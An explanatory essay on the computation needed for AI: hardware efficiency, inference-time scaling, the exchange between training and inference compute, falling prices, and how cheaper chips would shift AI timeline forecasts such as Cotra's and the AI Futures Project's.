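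On existing chips, a method that uses more operations can be faster. A team at ETH Zurich replaced each multiplication of large 64-bit matrices with dozens of 4-bit matrix multiplications. On Nvidia's B300, this was up to 83 times as fast as the chip's own 64-bit routine, according to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026). The method was faster because the B300 has a great deal of 4-bit hardware and very little 64-bit hardware.

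A sparse method can need fewer operations than a dense one and still cost more to run on a GPU. If it needed a tenth of the operations but ran at 2% utilisation, compared with 40% for the dense method, it would cost twice as much, and a developer choosing by cost would drop it.

Defenders of dense networks reply that these networks have kept outperforming the alternatives when developers tried them at scale. Some evidence supports this. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs by the number of operations, not by time or cost, and the transformer still did far better, so its success wasn't due only to how well it suits GPUs. The brain isn't clear evidence for sparse networks either. By Byrnes's rough comparison, GPT-3 used fewer operations per thought than the part of the cortex that does similar work, although it was also less capable.

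Developers have published few large-scale trials of methods that reduce the number of operations. BitNet used one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute, which is typical of the published work. Many leading models now use mixture-of-experts, a form of sparsity, so dense networks do not always win. The sparsity that has succeeded comes in blocks large enough for a GPU to process efficiently, as one would expect if hardware partly determined which methods work.

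Researchers can develop algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends this, partly because it creates a market for the hardware, and gives sparsity as an example. Researchers can also test a sparse method on GPUs and count the operations it would need on a chip that handled sparsity better, as long as they can pay for the extra GPU time that poor utilisation requires.

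A method that needed a tenth of the operations but ran at 2% utilisation would cost about $2.8 million to match a dense run of 10^24 FLOPs, at DeepSeek's price for H800s. The large companies can easily afford that trial. If a tenfold saving were visible at 10^24 FLOPs, one of them would probably have found it by now, though that company might have kept it secret. A saving that appeared only at 10^26 FLOPs would be much easier to miss, because the trial would cost about $280 million and the results of every smaller experiment would have been a reason not to run it.

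## Computation spent while the system works

Training is only part of the computation an AI system needs. The same trained model can fail a task when it answers immediately but succeed when it does a thousand times more computation. Within limits, developers can also use less computation in training and more on each task, or the reverse.

### Ways to use more computation on a task

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so the simplest way to do more computation on a problem is to write more tokens before answering. These tokens, called a chain of thought, record intermediate steps that serve as input for later ones. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, learn through reinforcement learning to break problems up, catch mistakes and change approach. On three tests of science and mathematics, a model without this ability would need about ten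 times the training compute to match one that has it, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026).

Another way is to run the model many times on the same problem and choose one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts would find a correct answer 63% of the time if it made 100 independent attempts, and almost always if it made 1,000. Real models do less well because their attempts tend to share the same mistakes. The system also has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy when the answer is a computer program with automatic tests or a proof that software can check, but not when it is a business plan.

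Tree search explores several partial solutions, drops the weak ones and extends the rest. The game-playing program AlphaZero chooses its moves this way.

Copies of a model can also work as a team. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how agents running the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that is meant to withstand quantum computers. It reports that one agent rejected the key idea too early, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed on the attack.

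### How scores rise with more computation

An early measurement comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In December 2024 the organisation behind the test tried a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two levels of computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

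| Attempts per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Minutes per puzzle | Price per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 335,000 | 1.3 | $26 | 75.7% |
| 1,024 | 57 million | 13.8 | $4,560 | 87.5% |

o3 got about half as many puzzles wrong, 12.5% instead of 24.3%, when it used about 170 times the computation. On average, its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. The larger run took only 11 times as long, so most of the attempts must have run in parallel.

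Even with the larger budget, o3 failed about 9% of a second, public set of puzzles that people find straightforward. OpenAI had trained this version on some of ARC-AGI's practice puzzles, which may have helped. More computation at run time helps only if training has produced a model that can use it. GPT-4o, an older model, had scored 5% on ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize argues that no amount of extra computation would have brought GPT-4 to o3's level.

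Later models show the same pattern of diminishing returns. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by half-year of release and compared their scores with the number of tokens they used. In every period, scores levelled off or fell beyond a certain number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most tests their scores levelled off later. The gain from each extra token showed no consistent trend.

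### Exchanging training for inference

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far extra inference compute can replace training compute. They fitted curves to published results and looked for combinations of training and inference compute that gave the same score. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute per answer could replace about nine-tenths of the training compute. They made an exception for tasks that depend on specific facts, which a model cannot work out by reasoning for longer.

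The rate depends on the method and the task:

| Method and task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in the board game Hex, weak play | 10 times | about 40 times |
| Tree search in Hex, strong play | about 40 times | about 13 times |
| Many attempts at a programming problem, ten of them submitted | 10 times | about 28 times |
| Many attempts at a programming problem, all of them checked | up to 10,000 times | 1 million times |

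The last row is the least reliable, because it extends the fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On a set of mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even when every answer was checked. In Hex, the trade-off between computation in training and computation during play disappears as the program approaches perfect play. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining methods could usually reduce computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

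More recent data fit the general rule. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in FLOPs used to run the models may be smaller still, since a model trained with less compute often has fewer parameters and does less arithmetic per token. If the weaker models had a third of the parameters, they would need less than five times the FLOPs. The comparison is rough because the two groups may also differ in age and training methods.

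In the Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. He also worries that extra inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs as capable as one trained with 10^27. The plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data are evidence against such a large jump.

Model size also affects how much a model gains from each extra token. OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much per token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, an easier test of agents.

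Training a small model for longer uses more compute in training but less each time the model runs. By the Chinchilla formula, a model half the size that minimises training compute can reach the same loss with about 20% more training compute. A model an eighth of that size needs about 100 times as much, and a model smaller than about a tenth of that size can't reach the same loss with any amount of data.

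Whether extra training or extra inference leads to less total computation depends on how often people will use the system. Suppose a model trained with 10^28 FLOPs can do a task with 10^17 FLOPs, and a model trained with 10^27 uses 30 times as many. The weaker model takes 9 × 10^27 fewer FLOPs to train but 2.9 × 10^18 more for each task. Its total computation is lower until users have given it about 3 billion tasks. For a million tasks, the extra inference is less than a thousandth of the computation saved in training.

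A company with many customers therefore has good reason to use more computation in training so that the model needs less each time it runs. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the size of new models, relative to the Chinchilla optimum, has halved about every 15 months. A developer that wants a few very difficult results can do the reverse, so the first system to reach human level on a given task may use far more computation per task than any public service offers.

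### A running model and a brain

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If it writes 50 tokens a second, its speed is

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

That is about 1/270 of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human brain, and below 10^13 FLOP/s, the low end of the range for the brain.

The comparison is loose, mainly because a token is not a unit of thought. Fifty tokens are about 37 words, roughly ten times what a person reads or hears in a second. The model would need only about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP/s to work at a person's pace. But a model may have to write thousands of tokens to reach a conclusion that a person reaches at a glance.

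Comparing totals for a whole task avoids some of this difficulty. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does 3.6 × 10^18 FLOPs in an hour, enough for DeepSeek-V3 to write 49 million tokens. In its larger configuration, o3 used 57 million tokens on each ARC-AGI puzzle. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but if it did as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3, it did more computation on one puzzle than a brain does in an hour. A model can do far fewer FLOPs per second than the brain and still do more computation on a task.

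The figure of 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s also leaves out attention and the memory needed to hold all the model's parameters. Unlike a language model, the brain controls a body, processes a constant stream of sights and sounds, and keeps learning. Nobody knows what share of the brain's computation goes to desk work. DeepSeek-V3 can't do all of that work, so its speed doesn't show that 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough.

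### From FLOPs to the cost of a task

The formula for the cost of training also gives the cost of a task if the number of tokens is known. For DeepSeek-V3, a million tokens take 7.4 × 10^16 FLOPs. At the chip rental price DeepSeek assumed, this arithmetic would cost 4 cents if the chips were fully used. Epoch AI lists the model at $0.48 per million tokens in its data on inference prices, about twelve times as much. The difference has to cover idle arithmetic units, the provider's other costs and any profit.

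At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. Those tokens cost about 9 cents at DeepSeek-V3's price and $14 at the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize used for o3. An office worker might cost $30 an hour. Both models are cheaper by the hour, but the comparison means little unless the model and the worker finish the same work.

ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 for each ARC-AGI puzzle they solved. o3 cost about five times as much per puzzle in its cheaper configuration and about 900 times as much in the other. By late 2026, AI had become cheaper than people for some expert work. GPT-6 Astra answered physics problems for less than $3 each. Such a problem can take an expert a day, which would cost $400 at $50 an hour.

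For work without a checkable answer, the buyer also has to pay someone to review the result:

cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of reviewing it) ÷ share accepted

Suppose an agent charges $5 for a project, a person spends $20 worth of time reviewing it, and clients accept 41% of the results, as evaluators did with Claude Fable 5.2's freelance projects. Each accepted project costs about $61, including $12 for the agent. If the agent's computation became free, the cost would still be about $49. A person would also have to do the rejected projects.

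### How fast prices are falling

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Epoch AI compared models on six benchmarks and found that the price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored higher for $0.12. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

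Those figures are prices per token, which can mislead if one model needs many more tokens than another. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) instead tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would take about two years and eight months for the cost of solving one puzzle to fall from o3's $4,560 to the $5 paid to a person.

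Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75 times a year at first, slowing to 4.7 times a year two years later. In their main example, a version of o3 from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, about 725 times less.

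A 13-fold fall in price is not evidence of a 13-fold fall in the computation a task needs, because prices can fall without any reduction in FLOPs. Chips get cheaper, and competition may force companies to give up the high margins they charge for a new ability. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that AI companies may also sell below cost while investors cover their losses. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) attributes only about a threefold yearly decline in prices to better algorithms.

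The newest models have not become cheaper in the same way. Du (2026) found that token prices halve about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but show almost no trend for flagship models. Reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. A buyer who always wants the best result may pay more each year, even as the price of matching last year's best result falls sharply. For this reason, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that high running costs may not hold back a new ability for long.

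### A result that cost $100,000

With a very large inference budget, Mythos agents found, developed and verified an attack on HAWK that halves the effective length of its keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a candidate for a US standard. The researcher who supervised the agents was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

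That is about $1,700 an hour, far more than a cryptographer earns. The full $100,000 would pay for six months of work by a researcher who costs $200,000 a year. That was still cheap if the weakness would otherwise have stayed hidden. But it is the cost of one success, and a fair average would include similar projects that found nothing.

Anthropic spent a similar amount on a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The agents wrote a billion tokens in about a week, as many as 33 copies of a model would write in that time at a constant 50 tokens a second. Two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves the method was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because a computer can run it from start to finish.

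### When faster inference hardware helps

Faster chips make the most difference when the steps of a task must run in sequence. A chain of thought can't be split among many chips to finish sooner the way separate attempts can. At 50 tokens a second, a million-token chain takes five and a half hours. A chip that generates each token in 23% of the time, as the Cerebras chip did with a small model, would finish in about an hour and a quarter. That could make long reasoning practical for tasks with a deadline, such as responding to a cyberattack.

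If the attempts are independent, a larger number of ordinary chips would do just as well, and the price per token matters more than the speed. Cheaper tokens help as long as scores are still rising with computation, but they do little for a model that has reached its plateau, or where nobody can tell which of its answers is right. Cheaper or faster computation also can't speed up the rest of a project. In the AES case, an infinitely fast chip would have saved the first week of about five.

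Hardware also limits how many systems can use this much computation at once. Epoch AI's Jason Li estimates that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Working without a break, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, though not necessarily as much finished work. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents. But if each task needed a team of 100 frontier agents, the chips could handle only 0.3 to 1.7 million tasks at a time.

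Cheaper inference can reduce the training compute needed for a given ability, even though an inference chip does not reduce the number of operations in a given training run. If the price per token falls to a tenth, a developer can use ten times as many tokens on each task for the same money. Ord estimates that this could replace a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining. The total number of FLOPs might still rise, because the system would do more work on every task.

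## What a better chip does to a forecast date

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast developers' effective compute will grow. Cotra's method and its successors come down to multiplying four yearly factors:

growth in effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × length of training run × algorithmic progress

If the growth stays constant, the waiting time is

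years = log(required FLOPs ÷ FLOPs of the largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Cotra's anchor for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOPs, which is 10^11 times what GPT-3 used in 2020. If training compute grew 3.6 times a year, developers would close that gap in about 20 years.

### Why the early forecasts were too late

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth that Cotra (2020) and Davidson (2023) assumed with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI's data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year. Crox's figure is 10.7, of which 3.6 comes from more physical computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. Cotra's factor for algorithms was only about 1.3, which leaves about 2.8 for physical computation. Correcting one factor at a time shows how much each error matters:

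| Assumption | Growth per year | Years from GPT-3 to 3 × 10^34 FLOPs | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson | 3.6 | 19.8 | 2040 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7 | 16.4 | 2036 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 | 12.0 | 2032 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 | 10.7 | 2031 |

Cotra's own median was about 2050, later than the first row, because she expected growth in spending to slow down.

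She had based her figure for algorithms mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which implies a factor of about 1.7 a year. She chose a lower figure because researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, while a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander explains that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simplest improvements. The task in Hernandez and Brown's study, matching AlexNet's accuracy, was easy by then.

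The newer factor of 3.0 is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 2 to 6, and the 3.0 includes gains from the transformer that Cotra already assumes in her anchors.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy added a feedback loop to Cotra's method. He estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. If effective compute grew at a constant 3.6 times a year, developers would cross that gap in 7.2 years, and at 10.7 times a year they would cross it in 3.9. In Davidson's model they cross it faster, because AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms along the way. According to Alexander, this brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

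Alexander also writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes to get that date. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOPs, measured with 2022 algorithms, after estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Crox admits that this percentage is hard to support with data. The 2030 figure is an average over three scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035.

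The forecast date still depends on how much computation human-level AI needs. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor matters little compared with algorithmic progress, but Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. Covering that gap takes 12.6 years at the old growth rate and 6.8 years at the new one.

Cotra's model should also have used wide ranges for its growth rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* contrasts her very wide range for the computation required with her guesses for prices, algorithms and spending. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it used single values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

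### A chip that is ten times cheaper

Suppose that a chip arrives tomorrow that does each operation for a tenth of the price. The required FLOPs stay the same, but every budget buys ten times as many. The date moves forward by the time that ordinary growth would have taken to produce the same gain:

log 10 ÷ log 3.6 = 1.8 years

log 10 ÷ log 10.7 = 1.0 year

A thousandfold gain would move the date by either 5.4 or 2.9 years, and neither figure depends on whether the requirement is 10^28 or 10^41 FLOPs.

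A better chip brings the forecast date forward only if it improves on the existing trend. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar already grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, or tenfold in 7.7 years. A chip that provides ten times as much computation per dollar 7.7 years from now would not change the date, because the forecast already includes that improvement.

A real chip would usually bring less than the full gain:

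| Case | Months earlier, at 3.6 times a year | Months earlier, at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain in all training, at once | 22 | 12 |
| Chip costs a tenth as much but uses the same power | 10 | 5 |
| Only a tenth of the chip budget can go to the new chip | 6 | 3 |
| Tenfold gain spread over ten years | 16 | 5 |
| Tenfold gain in inference only | 10 to 22 | 6 to 12 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's expectation that by 2030 the equipment to power the chips in a training run will cost about 40% as much as the chips. If the chips cost 100 and the power equipment costs 40, cutting the chip price to a tenth lowers the total from 140 to 50, a 2.8-fold reduction.

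The next two rows show the effect of a gain that arrives slowly. A manufacturer may supply only a small part of what developers want in the first year. If a tenth of the budget goes to the new chip, the average dollar buys 0.9 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 times as much computation. A gain spread evenly over ten years multiplies each year's growth factor by 1.26. The table uses a requirement of 100,000 times today's largest run, which developers reach before the whole gain has arrived. The faster everything else grows, the more of the gain arrives after developers have met the requirement.

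For inference, the table uses Ord's exchange rate between inference and pretraining, and assumes a task on which extra tokens still help. An inference chip can also lower the cost of training directly, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate attempts. If generating them made up half the cost of a training run, a chip that did it for a tenth of the price would cut the run's cost by a factor of 1.8. That equals about six months of growth at the old rate and three at the new one.

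### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, developers will eventually be able to afford almost any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution. By Nostalgebraist's figures, the model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if computers never improve again, and a 78% chance if they improve by the factor of about ten million that Cotra expected. Each tenfold improvement in hardware therefore adds about six percentage points on average.

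Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions of this kind, and that AI seems on course to reach human level before Moore's law breaks down. The growth formula supports this reply for forecasts of near dates. If computation per dollar stopped improving, growth would fall from 10.7 to 7.9 times a year, and the gap of 10^11 would take a year and a half longer to close. If growth had started from the old rate of 3.6 times a year, the delay would be six years.

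Nostalgebraist's objection is stronger for distant dates, because neither spending nor run length can keep growing for decades. Once both are flat, growth can come only from cheaper computation and better algorithms. With Cotra's factor for algorithms, it would be about 1.8 times a year (1.35 from hardware × 1.3 from algorithms). Hardware would contribute more than half of that on a logarithmic scale, and a tenfold cheaper chip would make the date about four years earlier.

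The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), people with a good record of predicting events, supplied their own values for some of the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* finds that those values imply a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, and that the trends in chip prices and spending could change the dates considerably. Asked directly for that probability, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%, so most of them apparently rejected the rest of the model.

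Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress rested on very little. That turned out to be the more important criticism.

### Limits that money cannot quickly remove

The tenfold calculation assumes that a developer with more money per operation can actually perform more operations. In 2024 Epoch AI examined what else could limit the largest training run by 2030:

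| Limit | Largest possible run, FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would be the first limit, followed by chip production. The largest training run would reach that size in early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year from Grok 4.

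The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster that needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOPs is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the run would take about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the best-supplied US company could gather about 8 gigawatts for one run.

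When power is the limit, a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation allows a run ten times as large, but a lower chip price alone does not allow a larger run. If a developer's power supply stopped growing, effective compute would grow only through better algorithms (3.0 times a year) and more efficient chips (1.28 times a year), or 3.8 times a year in total. A sudden tenfold gain in energy efficiency would then bring the forecast date forward by 1.7 years, more than it would while everything else is growing quickly. Epoch AI thinks developers could expand the power supply considerably within three to five years of deciding to, so the limit would mainly delay them.

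Chip supply has a similar effect. Epoch AI identified the bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. A new chip that needs as much of both per operation does not relieve the shortage, however cheap its arithmetic circuits are. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. In such a market, a manufacturer that makes chips more cheaply can keep the saving as profit.

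Run length is limited by progress itself. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms, so a very long run loses to a shorter one that starts later and finishes on the same day. If chips and algorithms together improve 3 × 1.35 = 4.05 times a year, the result of a run lasting L years is proportional to

L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or 0.71 years, which matches the 8.6 months Epoch AI gives as the longest sensible run. Run length has grown 1.4 times a year, so if runs stopped getting longer, effective compute would grow 7.6 times a year instead of 10.7. Faster chip progress would shorten the best run further, to 6.7 months if computation per dollar doubled every year.

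Growth in spending may make up for this. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although these totals include the cost of serving customers.

### Forecasts based on the speed of research

More recent forecasts depend less on a compute requirement derived from biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, still took their requirement from Cotra's method. The AI Futures Project instead estimated the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers to do so. It based its first estimate on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

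Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has serious weaknesses. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. In August 2026 the three forecasters added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They prefer uplift. They estimate how quickly the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles, then extend that trend to the level expected of an automated coder.

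In November METR published a study of Anthropic that led the forecasters to much earlier dates. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), at about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR concluded that a change in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

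From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

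| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three extend a measured trend and need no estimate of how many FLOPs a brain performs, but they have other weaknesses. The 80% is a guess, and staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. With other assumptions about how difficult the tests are, METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and 1.1 would be hardly any. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of four measures of ability, but linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which a company could have developed without AI doing its research.

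The forecasts have also changed direction. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario their group had published the year before. In November the group estimated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the same scenario. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many sceptics remain.

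In these forecasts, a better chip can bring the date forward by speeding up research, because researchers could run more experiments and more copies of an AI that helps them. Suppose the requirement is 100,000 times today's largest run and growth is 10.7 times a year. A tenfold cheaper chip alone would bring the date forward by about 12 months. If the extra experiments also raised algorithmic progress from 3 to 4 times a year, the date would move by about 17 months in total. The size of the gain from faster research is unknown, because some research depends more on ideas or on waiting for long training runs to finish.

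A fixed gain in hardware also saves less time when research is faster. If effective compute now grows 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, in line with METR's estimate for test scores, a tenfold cheaper chip saves about six months instead of twelve. In Davidson's model, a new chip takes a year to go from design to production, so if a superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, a chip that engineers start designing now will probably come too late to affect the date.
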